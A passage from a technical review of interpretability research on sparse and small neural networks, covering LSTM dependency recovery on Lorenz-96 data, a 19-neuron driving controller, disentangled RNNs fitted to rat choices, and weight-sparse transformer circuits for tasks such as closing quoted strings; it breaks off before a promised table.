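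They tested the results against the known dependencies in the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified climate model in which each variable depends on itself and three neighbours. A constant F sets how chaotic the system is. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a true dependency above a false one, so 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The comparison network is not recurrent and receives a fixed number of past values directly.

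| Data | Time points | Non-recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 500 | 95.7 | 76.1 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 1,000 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 500 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 1,000 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| Linear system | 500 | 93.5 | 63.6 |
| Linear system | 1,000 | 97.0 | 87.5 |

Both the LSTM and the non-recurrent network recover most of the structure from 1,000 time points. The LSTM does better on the more chaotic data and clearly worse elsewhere. For the linear system, Tank and colleagues attribute its worse performance to difficulty retaining earlier values. The non-recurrent network can also show how far back each dependency reaches, if the penalty treats longer delays as nested groups. The LSTM can't show this because it uses the same input weights at every step.

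The LSTM had a higher area under the ROC curve than every earlier method in the comparison on five simulated gene-expression data sets from the DREAM3 challenge, each with 100 series and only 966 time points. This is stronger evidence than the Lorenz results, because the simulations include hidden factors that are not among the network's inputs. Tank and colleagues also applied the LSTM to recordings of human movement, where it linked the two knees and found connections running down each arm. These links are plausible, but there is no true graph to compare them with.

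The scores on simulated data also don't show how to choose the penalty λ for real data. Tank and colleagues compute them by varying λ over a range and checking the ranking of dependencies. Someone with real data has to settle on one value, and the graph of body movements changes considerably with that choice. Even so, unlike the pruning experiments, their experiments test an explanation directly.

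### A driving controller with 19 neurons

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) makes the more ambitious claim that people can audit a sparse recurrent network that steers a car, meaning they can check how it reaches its decisions. A convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, reduces the camera picture to 32 features. A recurrent controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections then turns these features into a steering command.

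The designers use a sparse wiring plan taken from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* instead of pruning a dense network. As *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it, signals pass from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons and finally to motor neurons, with most of the feedback between interneurons and command neurons. Unusually, each neuron's time constant, which sets how quickly its state changes, varies with the input.

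An LSTM performed best on recorded driving, but it did not drive properly when Lechner and colleagues added noise to the camera images. The small controller coped well with such noise, according to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement from one of the institutes involved. This robustness is a good reason to prefer the small controller for driving, but it does not mean that anyone understands how the network works.

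In this work, interpretability includes robustness. Hasani (2020) uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably in the dissertation behind the project, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*. He defines them by whether a model achieves causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. He also says a model is more interpretable when people can better understand its internal dynamics and decisions. Only this last part matches the standard of human understanding.

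Lechner and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity and time constant during driving, and compared the combined activity of the controller's cells with that of a 64-cell LSTM. In the announcement, Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He adds that the network concentrates on the curbside and the horizon. That observation comes from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's response. The maps in the dissertation were computed for the convolutional layers, which process the images, so they do not describe the 19 neurons. The convolutional layers also contain most of the system's 75,000 trainable parameters.

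The activity plots do concern the controller, but they show only that a neuron's activity changes along with the steering. A neuron's activity could closely track the curve of the road even if the neuron has little effect on the steering. To establish its role, we would predict how the steering should change without that neuron, then disable it and compare the result with the prediction. Hasani's dissertation uses this kind of intervention on ordinary LSTMs, disabling cells to relate their behaviour to the network's accuracy. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), an earlier study of worm-inspired controllers, ranks neurons by their contribution to the output while a small robot parks. Such a ranking can be used to choose which neurons to disable first.

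It is also unclear how much the sparse wiring contributes. The controller has 253 connections, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every feature and every neuron connected to every neuron. The pruned speech networks are much sparser, but they have thousands of units, too many for a person to follow one by one. The controller has only 19 neurons, so a person can look at all of them whether or not they are sparsely connected.

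A later experiment supports this suspicion. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) used fully connected recurrent networks of 19 neurons for the same kind of lane-keeping task. It reports that all of them were interpretable to some degree, judged by how well their neurons' activity matched the shape of the road. This criterion is loose, and some networks met it better than others, but they all met it despite their dense wiring.

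A small network may not be easy to explain either. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) treats a compact network as a way to limit how many neurons a person has to analyse, and proposes that each neuron should also represent one type of learned strategy. A controller with only 19 neurons would still be difficult to explain if each neuron mixed several strategies.

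## Can a restricted network recover the rule that produced its data?

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how the 19-neuron driving controller steers, so nobody can check whether a proposed explanation is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a simple program, training a network to predict its recorded behaviour, and comparing what they find inside the network with the program. This test is stricter than the one Tank and colleagues used, in which the LSTMs only had to identify which series helped to predict which. The network should contain the right variables, the right dependencies between them and the right formula for updating each one.

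Such tests are useful to neuroscientists, who want to know what rules animals follow when they learn. A network that recovers a known rule might also find rules that neuroscientists haven't discovered yet.

### Three artificial agents

Much of this work uses the two-armed bandit task. On each trial, an animal or a program chooses left or right and may receive a reward. The chance of a reward on each side drifts over time. Miller and colleagues tested their disentangled RNN on data from two programs that perform this task and one that performs a different task.

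The Q-learning agent keeps two numbers, Q-left and Q-right, each a running average of recent rewards on one side. After each choice, the value of the chosen side becomes 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the reward, which is 1 or 0. The other value stays the same. If Q-left is 0.5, a rewarded left choice raises it to 0.65 and an unrewarded one lowers it to 0.35. The agent chooses the side with the higher value more often.

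The actor-critic agent also keeps two numbers. V is a running average of all rewards from both sides, and Θ is the agent's current preference for left over right. After each choice, Θ moves towards the chosen side if the reward exceeds V and away from it if the reward is below V. Θ also decays by 5 percent per trial.

In the other task, two streams of pulses arrive and the agent reports which had more pulses. The bounded accumulator stores one number, the difference between the two counts so far, and stops updating it once it reaches a fixed positive or negative bound.

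### A penalty on information

The disentangled RNN has five hidden units, which Miller and colleagues call latent variables. A separate small network updates each of them, using the latest observations and the previous values of all five. It outputs a target u_t and a weight w_t, and the latent moves towards the target:

z_t = (1 − w_t) z̃_{t−1} + w_t u_t

This form can express Q-learning exactly. For Q-left, the target is the reward, and the weight is 0.3 after a left choice and 0 after a right one.

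Each latent passes through a noisy bottleneck on its way to the next step, which is why the equation has z̃ instead of z. Every input to every update network passes through another bottleneck. With two observations and five latents as possible inputs to five update networks, there are 35 of these input bottlenecks. Each bottleneck multiplies its input x by a learned number m and adds Gaussian noise with a learned variance σ. The network pays a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the bottleneck's output and a standard normal distribution. For a single value, the penalty is

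½(m²x² + σ − 1 − ln σ)

If m is 0 and σ is 1, the output is pure noise, no information gets through, and the penalty is zero. Passing a value accurately requires a small σ, which makes −ln σ large. For x = 1, m = 1 and σ = 0.01, the penalty is about 2.3. The total loss is

L = prediction loss + β Σ_b Σ_t KL( N(m_b x_{b,t}, σ_b) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where b runs over the bottlenecks and t over the time steps. A larger β makes information more expensive, so training closes every bottleneck that doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify its cost.

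The bottlenecks make the dependencies sparse but not the weights. Each update network is densely connected, with three hidden layers of five units, but only a few inputs reach it. Unlike Tank and colleagues' group penalty, the bottlenecks also restrict which latents can affect one another.

### What the network recovered

The table shows what a network needs to reproduce each agent. A variable's own previous value counts as an input only if the update network needs it to compute w or u.

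| Agent | Variables | Inputs to the update rules |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 4: choice and reward for each value |
| Actor-critic | 2 | 5: reward for V; choice, reward, V and Θ for Θ |
| Bounded accumulator | 1 | 3: left pulses, right pulses and the current total |

Miller and colleagues trained one network on 500,000 simulated choices by the Q-learning agent. Two of its five latents kept open bottlenecks and closely followed Q-left and Q-right, although they were centred on 0 instead of 0.5. Each changed only after a choice of its own side. The other three latents stayed near zero. In the network trained on the actor-critic agent, one latent received only the reward and followed V. Another received the choice, the reward and the first latent, and followed Θ. For the accumulator, one latent remained, and its update rule was correct.

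These results depend on β. Miller and colleagues trained three networks on each data set at each of nine values of β. Networks had too few open bottlenecks and predicted less well if β was too high, and they predicted well but had more open bottlenecks than the agent needed if it was too low. When the number of open bottlenecks was right, manual inspection showed that the structure was also right. Researchers could have found these networks without knowing the answer, by choosing the simplest network that predicted well. This matters for animal data, where nobody knows the right number in advance.

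The test conditions still favoured the method. The network's update formula closely resembles the Q-learning rule, the agents have at most two variables, and the data set contains half a million choices, which few animal experiments produce. Miller and colleagues expect the method to struggle with considerably more complex tasks, perhaps because those would require impractically large data sets.

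### From known rules to rats

Miller and colleagues then fitted the network to the choices of 20 rats performing the bandit task. Earlier work on the same rats produced a hand-built model with three parts: a fast tendency to seek rewards, a slower tendency to repeat choices and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". On held-out sessions, the disentangled RNN with a penalty of β = 0.001 predicted choices slightly better than this model and about as well as a tuned LSTM. With β = 0.003, it roughly matched the hand-built model. They report no such match for the two stronger penalties, 0.01 and 0.03.

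Miller and colleagues show how the explanation for one rat changes with β. At β = 0.03, the network has one latent, which mixes reward-seeking with repetition. At 0.01, it has a second, slower latent that only tracks repetition. At 0.003, it adds a third, very slow latent that changes how the other two update. In the hand-built model, by contrast, the slow component affects choices directly and doesn't change the other components. Miller and colleagues are unsure whether the pattern they found agrees with any existing model. The networks that are easiest to read predict less well, and the more accurate network has a feature that may or may not exist in the rat.

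Behaviour alone can't show whether a network has recovered the rule that produced its data, because different internal rules can produce the same choices. Miller and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses. Experimenters could test a hypothesis by setting one of the network's latents to zero on some trials, silencing brain activity in the rat on the same trials, and checking whether the rat's choices change as the network predicts.

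The results were more reassuring for rats that listened for clicks on their left and right. In one example, the network had a single latent that added up clicks and slowly leaked. In another, a second latent dropped after each click and weakened the effect of further clicks while it gradually recovered. This resembles sensory adaptation, which researchers had already included in hand-built models of such tasks.

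### Dopamine and human generalisation

Brain recordings offer a further check. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a disentangled RNN to predict choices, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict dopamine responses from the frozen latents and the current choice and reward. They tried this on data from a Q-learning agent whose simulated dopamine signal was the reward minus the value of the chosen side. The second network used the same two latents that the first used to predict choices.

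They repeated this with mice. The comparison model is a form of Q-learning in which values fade. The model without memory uses only the average dopamine responses to reward and to no reward.

| Model | Choice score (higher is better) | Dopamine error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled RNN | 0.602 | 1.655 |
| Q-learning, fitted to choices | 0.617 | 2.935 |
| Q-learning, fitted to dopamine | 0.500 | 1.672 |
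| No memory | 0.500 | 2.218 |

The disentangled RNN predicts choices slightly worse than a hand-built model fitted to choices, and dopamine slightly better than one fitted to dopamine. Its advantage is that it predicts both from one set of latents. Jain and colleagues stress that the dopamine predictions in mice relied on the latents that also predicted choices, even though they had reopened the latents closed in the first stage of training. This finding may be less informative than it seems, because closed latents stayed near zero in the 2023 Q-learning experiment, and if the same happened here, the reopened latents contained little for the dopamine network to use.

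*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to people who learn an abstract structure and apply it to new versions of a task. The researchers first trained the network on artificial data from a hand-built model that represents each situation by the situations likely to follow it. They then continued training on data from 41 participants. The network reproduced how people learned, using a few latents that matched the structure of the task. But those latents could have come from the hand-built model, so comparing them before and after the training on human data would help.

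### Networks with one to four units

A simpler way to limit a network is to give it very few units. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted GRUs to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. On animal data, networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than the classical models and as well as larger networks. Two units were best for monkeys in a task where the better option switches without warning, and four were best for mice in a more complicated task. A network with a given number of units also beat every classical model with the same number of variables.

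Such a network has few variables but not few parameters. A GRU with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical classical model, so its update rules can have more complicated shapes. Ji-An and colleagues explain these rules by plotting preference against change in preference. The preference is

L = ln( probability of option 1 / probability of option 2 )

which is zero if the two options are equally likely and positive if option 1 is more likely. Each trial is a point, with L on the horizontal axis and the change in L on the vertical axis. In a one-variable model, the points for each combination of choice and outcome form a single curve. In a simple learning model with a learning rate of 0.3 and a maximum preference of 3, the curves are straight lines:

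| Last trial | Change in L | L where the change is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, reward | 0.3(3 − L) | 3 |
| Option 1, no reward | −0.3L | 0 |
| Option 2, no reward | −0.3L | 0 |
| Option 2, reward | −0.3(3 + L) | −3 |

The steepness of each line is the learning rate, and the point where it crosses zero is where L would settle if the same trial kept repeating. By contrast, a Bayesian model, which assumes that one option is always better, treats a failure on option 1 like a success on option 2, so repeated failures never lead to indifference.

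A one-unit network fitted to a monkey gave a plot closer to that of the simple learning model, but its lines were curved, which means the learning rate depended on the current preference. The two lines for unrewarded trials also separated when the preference was strong. None of the classical models in the comparison had these features. In a two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues wrote this rule as a short formula in a hand-built model, which predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This is good evidence that they had understood the network.

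They also used the plots to explain an artificial network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage task. Earlier work had concluded from such a network's behaviour that it planned with a learned model of the task. But this network's plot looked more like the Bayesian model's, with small deviations that depended on the history of inputs.

The networks need more data than classical models, requiring 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they predicted better. In one of the mouse tasks, Ji-An and colleagues cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350 by distillation. They trained a large network on all the mice, then trained a tiny network for each mouse to match the large network's predicted probabilities. They used the same approach for people, who had completed only 150 to 200 trials each. Networks with 5 to 20 units fitted the human data best, although even those with 2 to 4 units beat classical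 models with the same number of variables. Twenty dimensions cannot be plotted directly, so for networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues approximated each update with a linear formula and examined its coefficients.

### Few units or few dependencies?

To test whether small size alone is enough, Miller and colleagues fitted ordinary two-unit GRUs to their three artificial agents. The networks often recovered Q-learning. For the actor-critic and the accumulator, each unit's update depended on the other unit and on both inputs, though neither agent works that way. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because on the actor-critic data the normalised likelihood (the average probability per choice) was only 0.02 percentage points higher with 14 units than with two. In ten-unit networks, the two main directions of activity didn't correspond to the agents' variables either.

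Limiting the number of units therefore limits how many variables a network has without determining which variables it uses. This hardly matters with one unit, because the preference plot shows everything the network retains. With two or more units, the network needs another constraint to keep the variables separate. In the disentangled RNN, the penalty on dependencies seems to provide it.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Ji-An and colleagues, who restricted more than the size of their tiny networks. They also trained them with an ℓ1 penalty on the recurrent weights, and in the two-unit network with the drifting values, each unit fed into only one option. Both choices could make the units easier to read. None of these studies compares the two methods on matched data, and human behaviour that takes 5 to 20 units to model would be a good test case.

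Both methods also build in assumptions. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that predefined constraints limit the methods' ability to discover new mechanisms, and uses language models to propose candidate models instead. Hybrid models, such as those in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, combine parts of a hand-built model with a neural network.

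Larger networks can also be misleading benchmarks. *Excessive Flexibility?* shows that a recurrent network can adapt to differences between individuals by storing information about their past behaviour in its hidden state. If a network trained on many people predicts better than a classical model, its advantage may come from this adaptation rather than from a better learning rule.

### Turning a network into a program

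An explanation written as a program is easier to check than a plot because we can run it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of trained recurrent networks into Python code. For each of 62 tasks on sequences of bits or integers, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last five numbers, they searched for the smallest network with perfect test accuracy. They report that the weights of these networks still usually look random, which is further evidence that a small network isn't necessarily easy to explain.

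The method then simplifies the weights and groups the hidden states into clusters. If the clusters form a regular grid, it labels each one with integers. If the number of clusters is a power of two, it can label them with bits. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that map the old labels and the new input to the new labels and the output.

For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The extracted program sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of three bits are 1 (the two input digits and the old carry), which is the method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have established for the network itself.

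The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Every network had solved its task perfectly, so the 30 failures were in recovering the program from the network. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the grid enough to put a few wrong integers in the table. Others, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

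### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Without the simplification step, the program for summing the last five numbers had five variables with update rules such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". The step turned this into a program that stores the last five inputs and adds them up, reducing the references to old variables in the five update rules from 13 to 4. Both programs give the same answers but describe the memory differently.

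In a network whose recurrence is linear, any invertible matrix A defines a new set of coordinates, h′ = Ah. The outputs stay the same if the weights change to

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, U′ = UA⁻¹

Suppose the recurrence matrix W has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Each unit keeps 70 percent of its own value and receives 20 percent of the other's, so all four weights are nonzero. We can describe the same state by s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The recurrence matrix is then diagonal, so s and d don't interact. Without new input, s shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and d to 0.5. Whether the units affect each other therefore depends on the coordinates we choose.

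Making the recurrent weights sparser can also make other parts of the network denser. Suppose each input originally feeds one unit and each output depends on one unit. Then W has four nonzero weights and V and U have two each, for a total of eight. In the new coordinates, W has two, but V and U have four each, for a total of ten.

The same choice arises in Q-learning. Instead of Q-left and Q-right, a network could store their sum S and difference D. After a left choice with reward r, the updates would be

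S_new = 0.85S − 0.15D + 0.3r

D_new = 0.85D − 0.15S + 0.3r

After a right choice, some of the signs change. Each update now depends on the choice, the reward and the other variable, for a total of six inputs instead of four. This difference pushes the disentangled RNN toward Q-left and Q-right but has no such effect on an ordinary GRU.

Counting dependencies doesn't always identify the variables, though. In the actor-critic agent, we could replace Θ with Θ + V. The new variable's update would still use the choice, the reward, V and its own value, so the total would still be five. Similarly, in one example from *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, the factors can be only partly recovered because of a single extra dependency between them. The disentangled RNN still found a latent that followed Θ, perhaps because carrying V in two latents would have used more information.

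A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom to change coordinates. A change of coordinates keeps the network's form only if applying the nonlinearity before or after the change gives the same result. With the ReLU, adding two units fails this test. For the values 1 and −1, applying the ReLU and then adding gives 1, but adding first gives 0. The only changes that always work are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The linear recurrent layers in current language models have no such nonlinearity between steps, so their individual state entries aren't special unless another part of the layer makes them so.

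Even with the ReLU, the network can be rewritten exactly with mixed units if its original units never reach zero. In the two-unit example, positive inputs and a positive starting state keep both units positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and s and d describe the network as well as the original units do. Even when a nonlinearity rules out exact rewrites of a network, training can still find a different network with mixed units that predicts almost as well, as it did in the two-unit GRUs.

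## Does weight sparsity make explanations smaller at equal accuracy?

Researchers can check an explanation against the program that generated the data if they wrote that program. Language models have no such program, so researchers often measure how much of the model a behaviour needs. If sparse weights make models easier to explain, a behaviour should need fewer connections in a sparse model than in an equally accurate dense one. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from transformers.

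### How to find a circuit

Gao and colleagues use 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model reads Python code with an open string and has to close it with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they search for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The parts they can remove, called nodes, are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream, the vector that carries information between a transformer's layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

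Each node has a mask. A mask of 1 leaves the node alone, and a mask of 0 freezes it at its average activation over the training text. The search leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the masks to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. The masks have the same problem as the ℓ0 count, a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Gao and colleagues substitute the slope of a smooth curve during training. They then find the number of nodes at which the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15, and count the remaining edges. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, while guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69.

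A candidate circuit should be both sufficient and necessary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measure both properties with the margin, which is the model's score for the right answers minus its score for the wrong ones:

sufficiency = (margin with only the circuit) / (margin of the full model)

necessity = (margin of the full model) − (margin without the circuit)

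If the margin is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.5 without it, sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 3.5. We need both tests because a model may contain two copies of the same mechanism. Each copy is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works when one is removed.

The ratio can also make a circuit look better than it is. If the margin is still 1 when every node is frozen, an empty circuit has a sufficiency of 0.25. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the margin with every node frozen from both the numerator and denominator, so an empty circuit scores 0.

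### Why the models need equal loss

A model can have a small circuit because it learned less. If most strings in the data use double quotation marks, a poor model might always predict a double mark, which takes almost no circuit. Requiring the same task loss from both models rules this out, but the comparison can still be unfair if one model does the chosen task well and predicts the rest of the text badly, because its neurons then have fewer other uses and are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues therefore compare circuits at the same task loss, using models that also have similar loss on the whole training distribution.

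Yan and colleagues are stricter and generally compare circuits only if the models' losses differ by at most 0.001 before pruning. This is especially important because their sufficiency score measures each circuit against its own model. If a weak model has a margin of 1, its circuit needs a margin of only 0.9 to score as well as the circuit in the example above.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues' sparse models start training with dense weights, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. The fraction of nonzero weights is the same in every matrix. At comparable training loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, averaged over the tasks. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since disabling them severely damaged performance.

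Part of such a reduction could come from counting edges. A dense model has 400 edges from one set of 20 nodes to another, whereas a model with 1 in 100 weights nonzero would have about 4 if its zeros were placed at random. Counting nodes avoids this problem. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes in two-layer models trained on simple stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was more modest. Drori compared the circuits at equal task loss but did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights.

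Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero shrank the circuits but worsened the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. For example, a square matrix with 16,384 nonzero weights is completely dense at a width of 128, and each unit has 128 inputs. At a width of 1,024, each unit has 16 inputs on average, and training can place the nonzero weights in any of about a million positions. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

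Comparing models at equal accuracy also leaves out how much computation they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the H100 processor, the units built for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that the method is still attractive because zero weights are a simple way to ensure that few units interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the extra computation as a current limitation, along with the difficulty of keeping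 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Because of this inefficiency, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading language model this way. They instead tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention or neuron layer. The training loss is lower when a computation can start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the predictions.

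In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to translate this change and apply it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model has a pattern of activity with the expected effect on its output, but not that it computes this pattern through the same nodes and edges as the sparse model.

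Yan and colleagues converted an existing dense model, the older language model GPT-2 Small, into a sparse one. They approximated each of its 48 attention and neuron matrices by the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the nonzero values. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained with sparse weights from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights, but the conversion needed less than 1 percent as much text. On two tasks, the two models had circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two tasks, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model did almost no damage, or even improved its answers.

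This is a poor result for sparse training, but the comparison model was only about 68 percent sparse and had no limit on its active units. Yan and colleagues also selected nodes by their estimated individual effects, a method that gave much larger circuits than trained masks when Gao and colleagues compared the two. The final step of the conversion trains the new matrices to predict text rather than to copy GPT-2, so the circuits may describe the converted model better than they describe GPT-2.

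### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer encodes the opening quotation mark in two neurons, a detector and a classifier. The detector is positive for either kind of mark, while the classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then retrieves the classifier's value. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this head, the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token with a large key, the opening mark. It copies a positive value if that mark was double and a negative value if it was single. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely.

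The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, 32 of which play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think a person could have found this circuit by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance.

The researchers are less optimistic about the circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This method is flawed because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but so does one bracket among 5 tokens, and two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and that unmatched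 brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two. Both attacks worked, and similarly capable dense models were vulnerable too. These successful predictions are better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because the mistakes had not been used to find the circuit.

The diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it is much simpler than the model. The channels it shows have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and it omits another 59 units with 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

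Sparser weights made circuits smaller, but they seemed to make individual nodes harder to simplify. A node is easier to describe if it is either on or off, so Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values and measured how well the circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights generally did better.

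### When the circuit is not in the model

Searching for nodes to remove is a kind of training, because there are more than 10^57 ways to keep 30 nodes out of 1,000. Drori tested whether this search could find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. The task was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. For the sensible version of the task, where the correct continuations are "he" and "she", the circuit had about 10 nodes.

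In another task, the model predicts the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. In these sentences, choosing the opposite gender to the second name also gives the right answer. The full model mostly used the correct rule, since it gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these found a circuit that used the second-name rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

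Pruning can also change what a node means. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one. An attention head that attended to the name in the full model attended equally to every token when it was part of the circuit.

Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori's procedure also differed in setting removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits. Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter on the post was surprised because they had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits.

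Another commenter suggested that the search exploits nodes that cancel each other. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. Together they don't change the score, but a circuit that keeps the first and removes the second appears to solve the task. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the unselected nodes to remove. The adversary would leave the second node in, and the circuit would no longer appear to solve the task.

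Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each removed node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass. This objection doesn't apply to the bracket attacks because they worked on the full model.

The removal method also matters for networks that researchers prune after training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined pruned vision transformers, which classify images. When the circuits matched their models' behaviour equally closely, those in the pruned models were larger than those in the dense model by 0.57 to 0.84 percent of all nodes. Replacing activations with averages disrupts pruned models more, which could inflate the size of their circuits. When researchers used activations from other images instead, the circuits of one 70 percent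 sparse model were still larger, but those of a 90 percent sparse model were not clearly different. Pruning a trained network therefore doesn't seem to bring the benefit that Gao and colleagues obtained by training with few weights.

Sparse activations may also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to identify new examples. It was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Circuits in the sparse model needed a median of 12 neurons, but each circuit explained only a single prompt, not a whole task. Arora and colleagues argue that the neurons of ordinary language models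 already give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders. If so, counting edges may exaggerate how hard dense models are to explain.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested rules that cover all the text a model was trained on. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write 100 candidate rules describing those tokens. Each rule is a small program that returns true or false for every token.

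To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule was true, and then everywhere except where it was false. Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

The inverse score is calculated like recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule is false. For example, suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.008, the inverse score is 0.2. The rule's overall score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse score, which is 0.8 here. A rule needs at least 0.75 to pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject rules that are true for more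 than half of all tokens, because a rule that is always true would score perfectly without explaining anything.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

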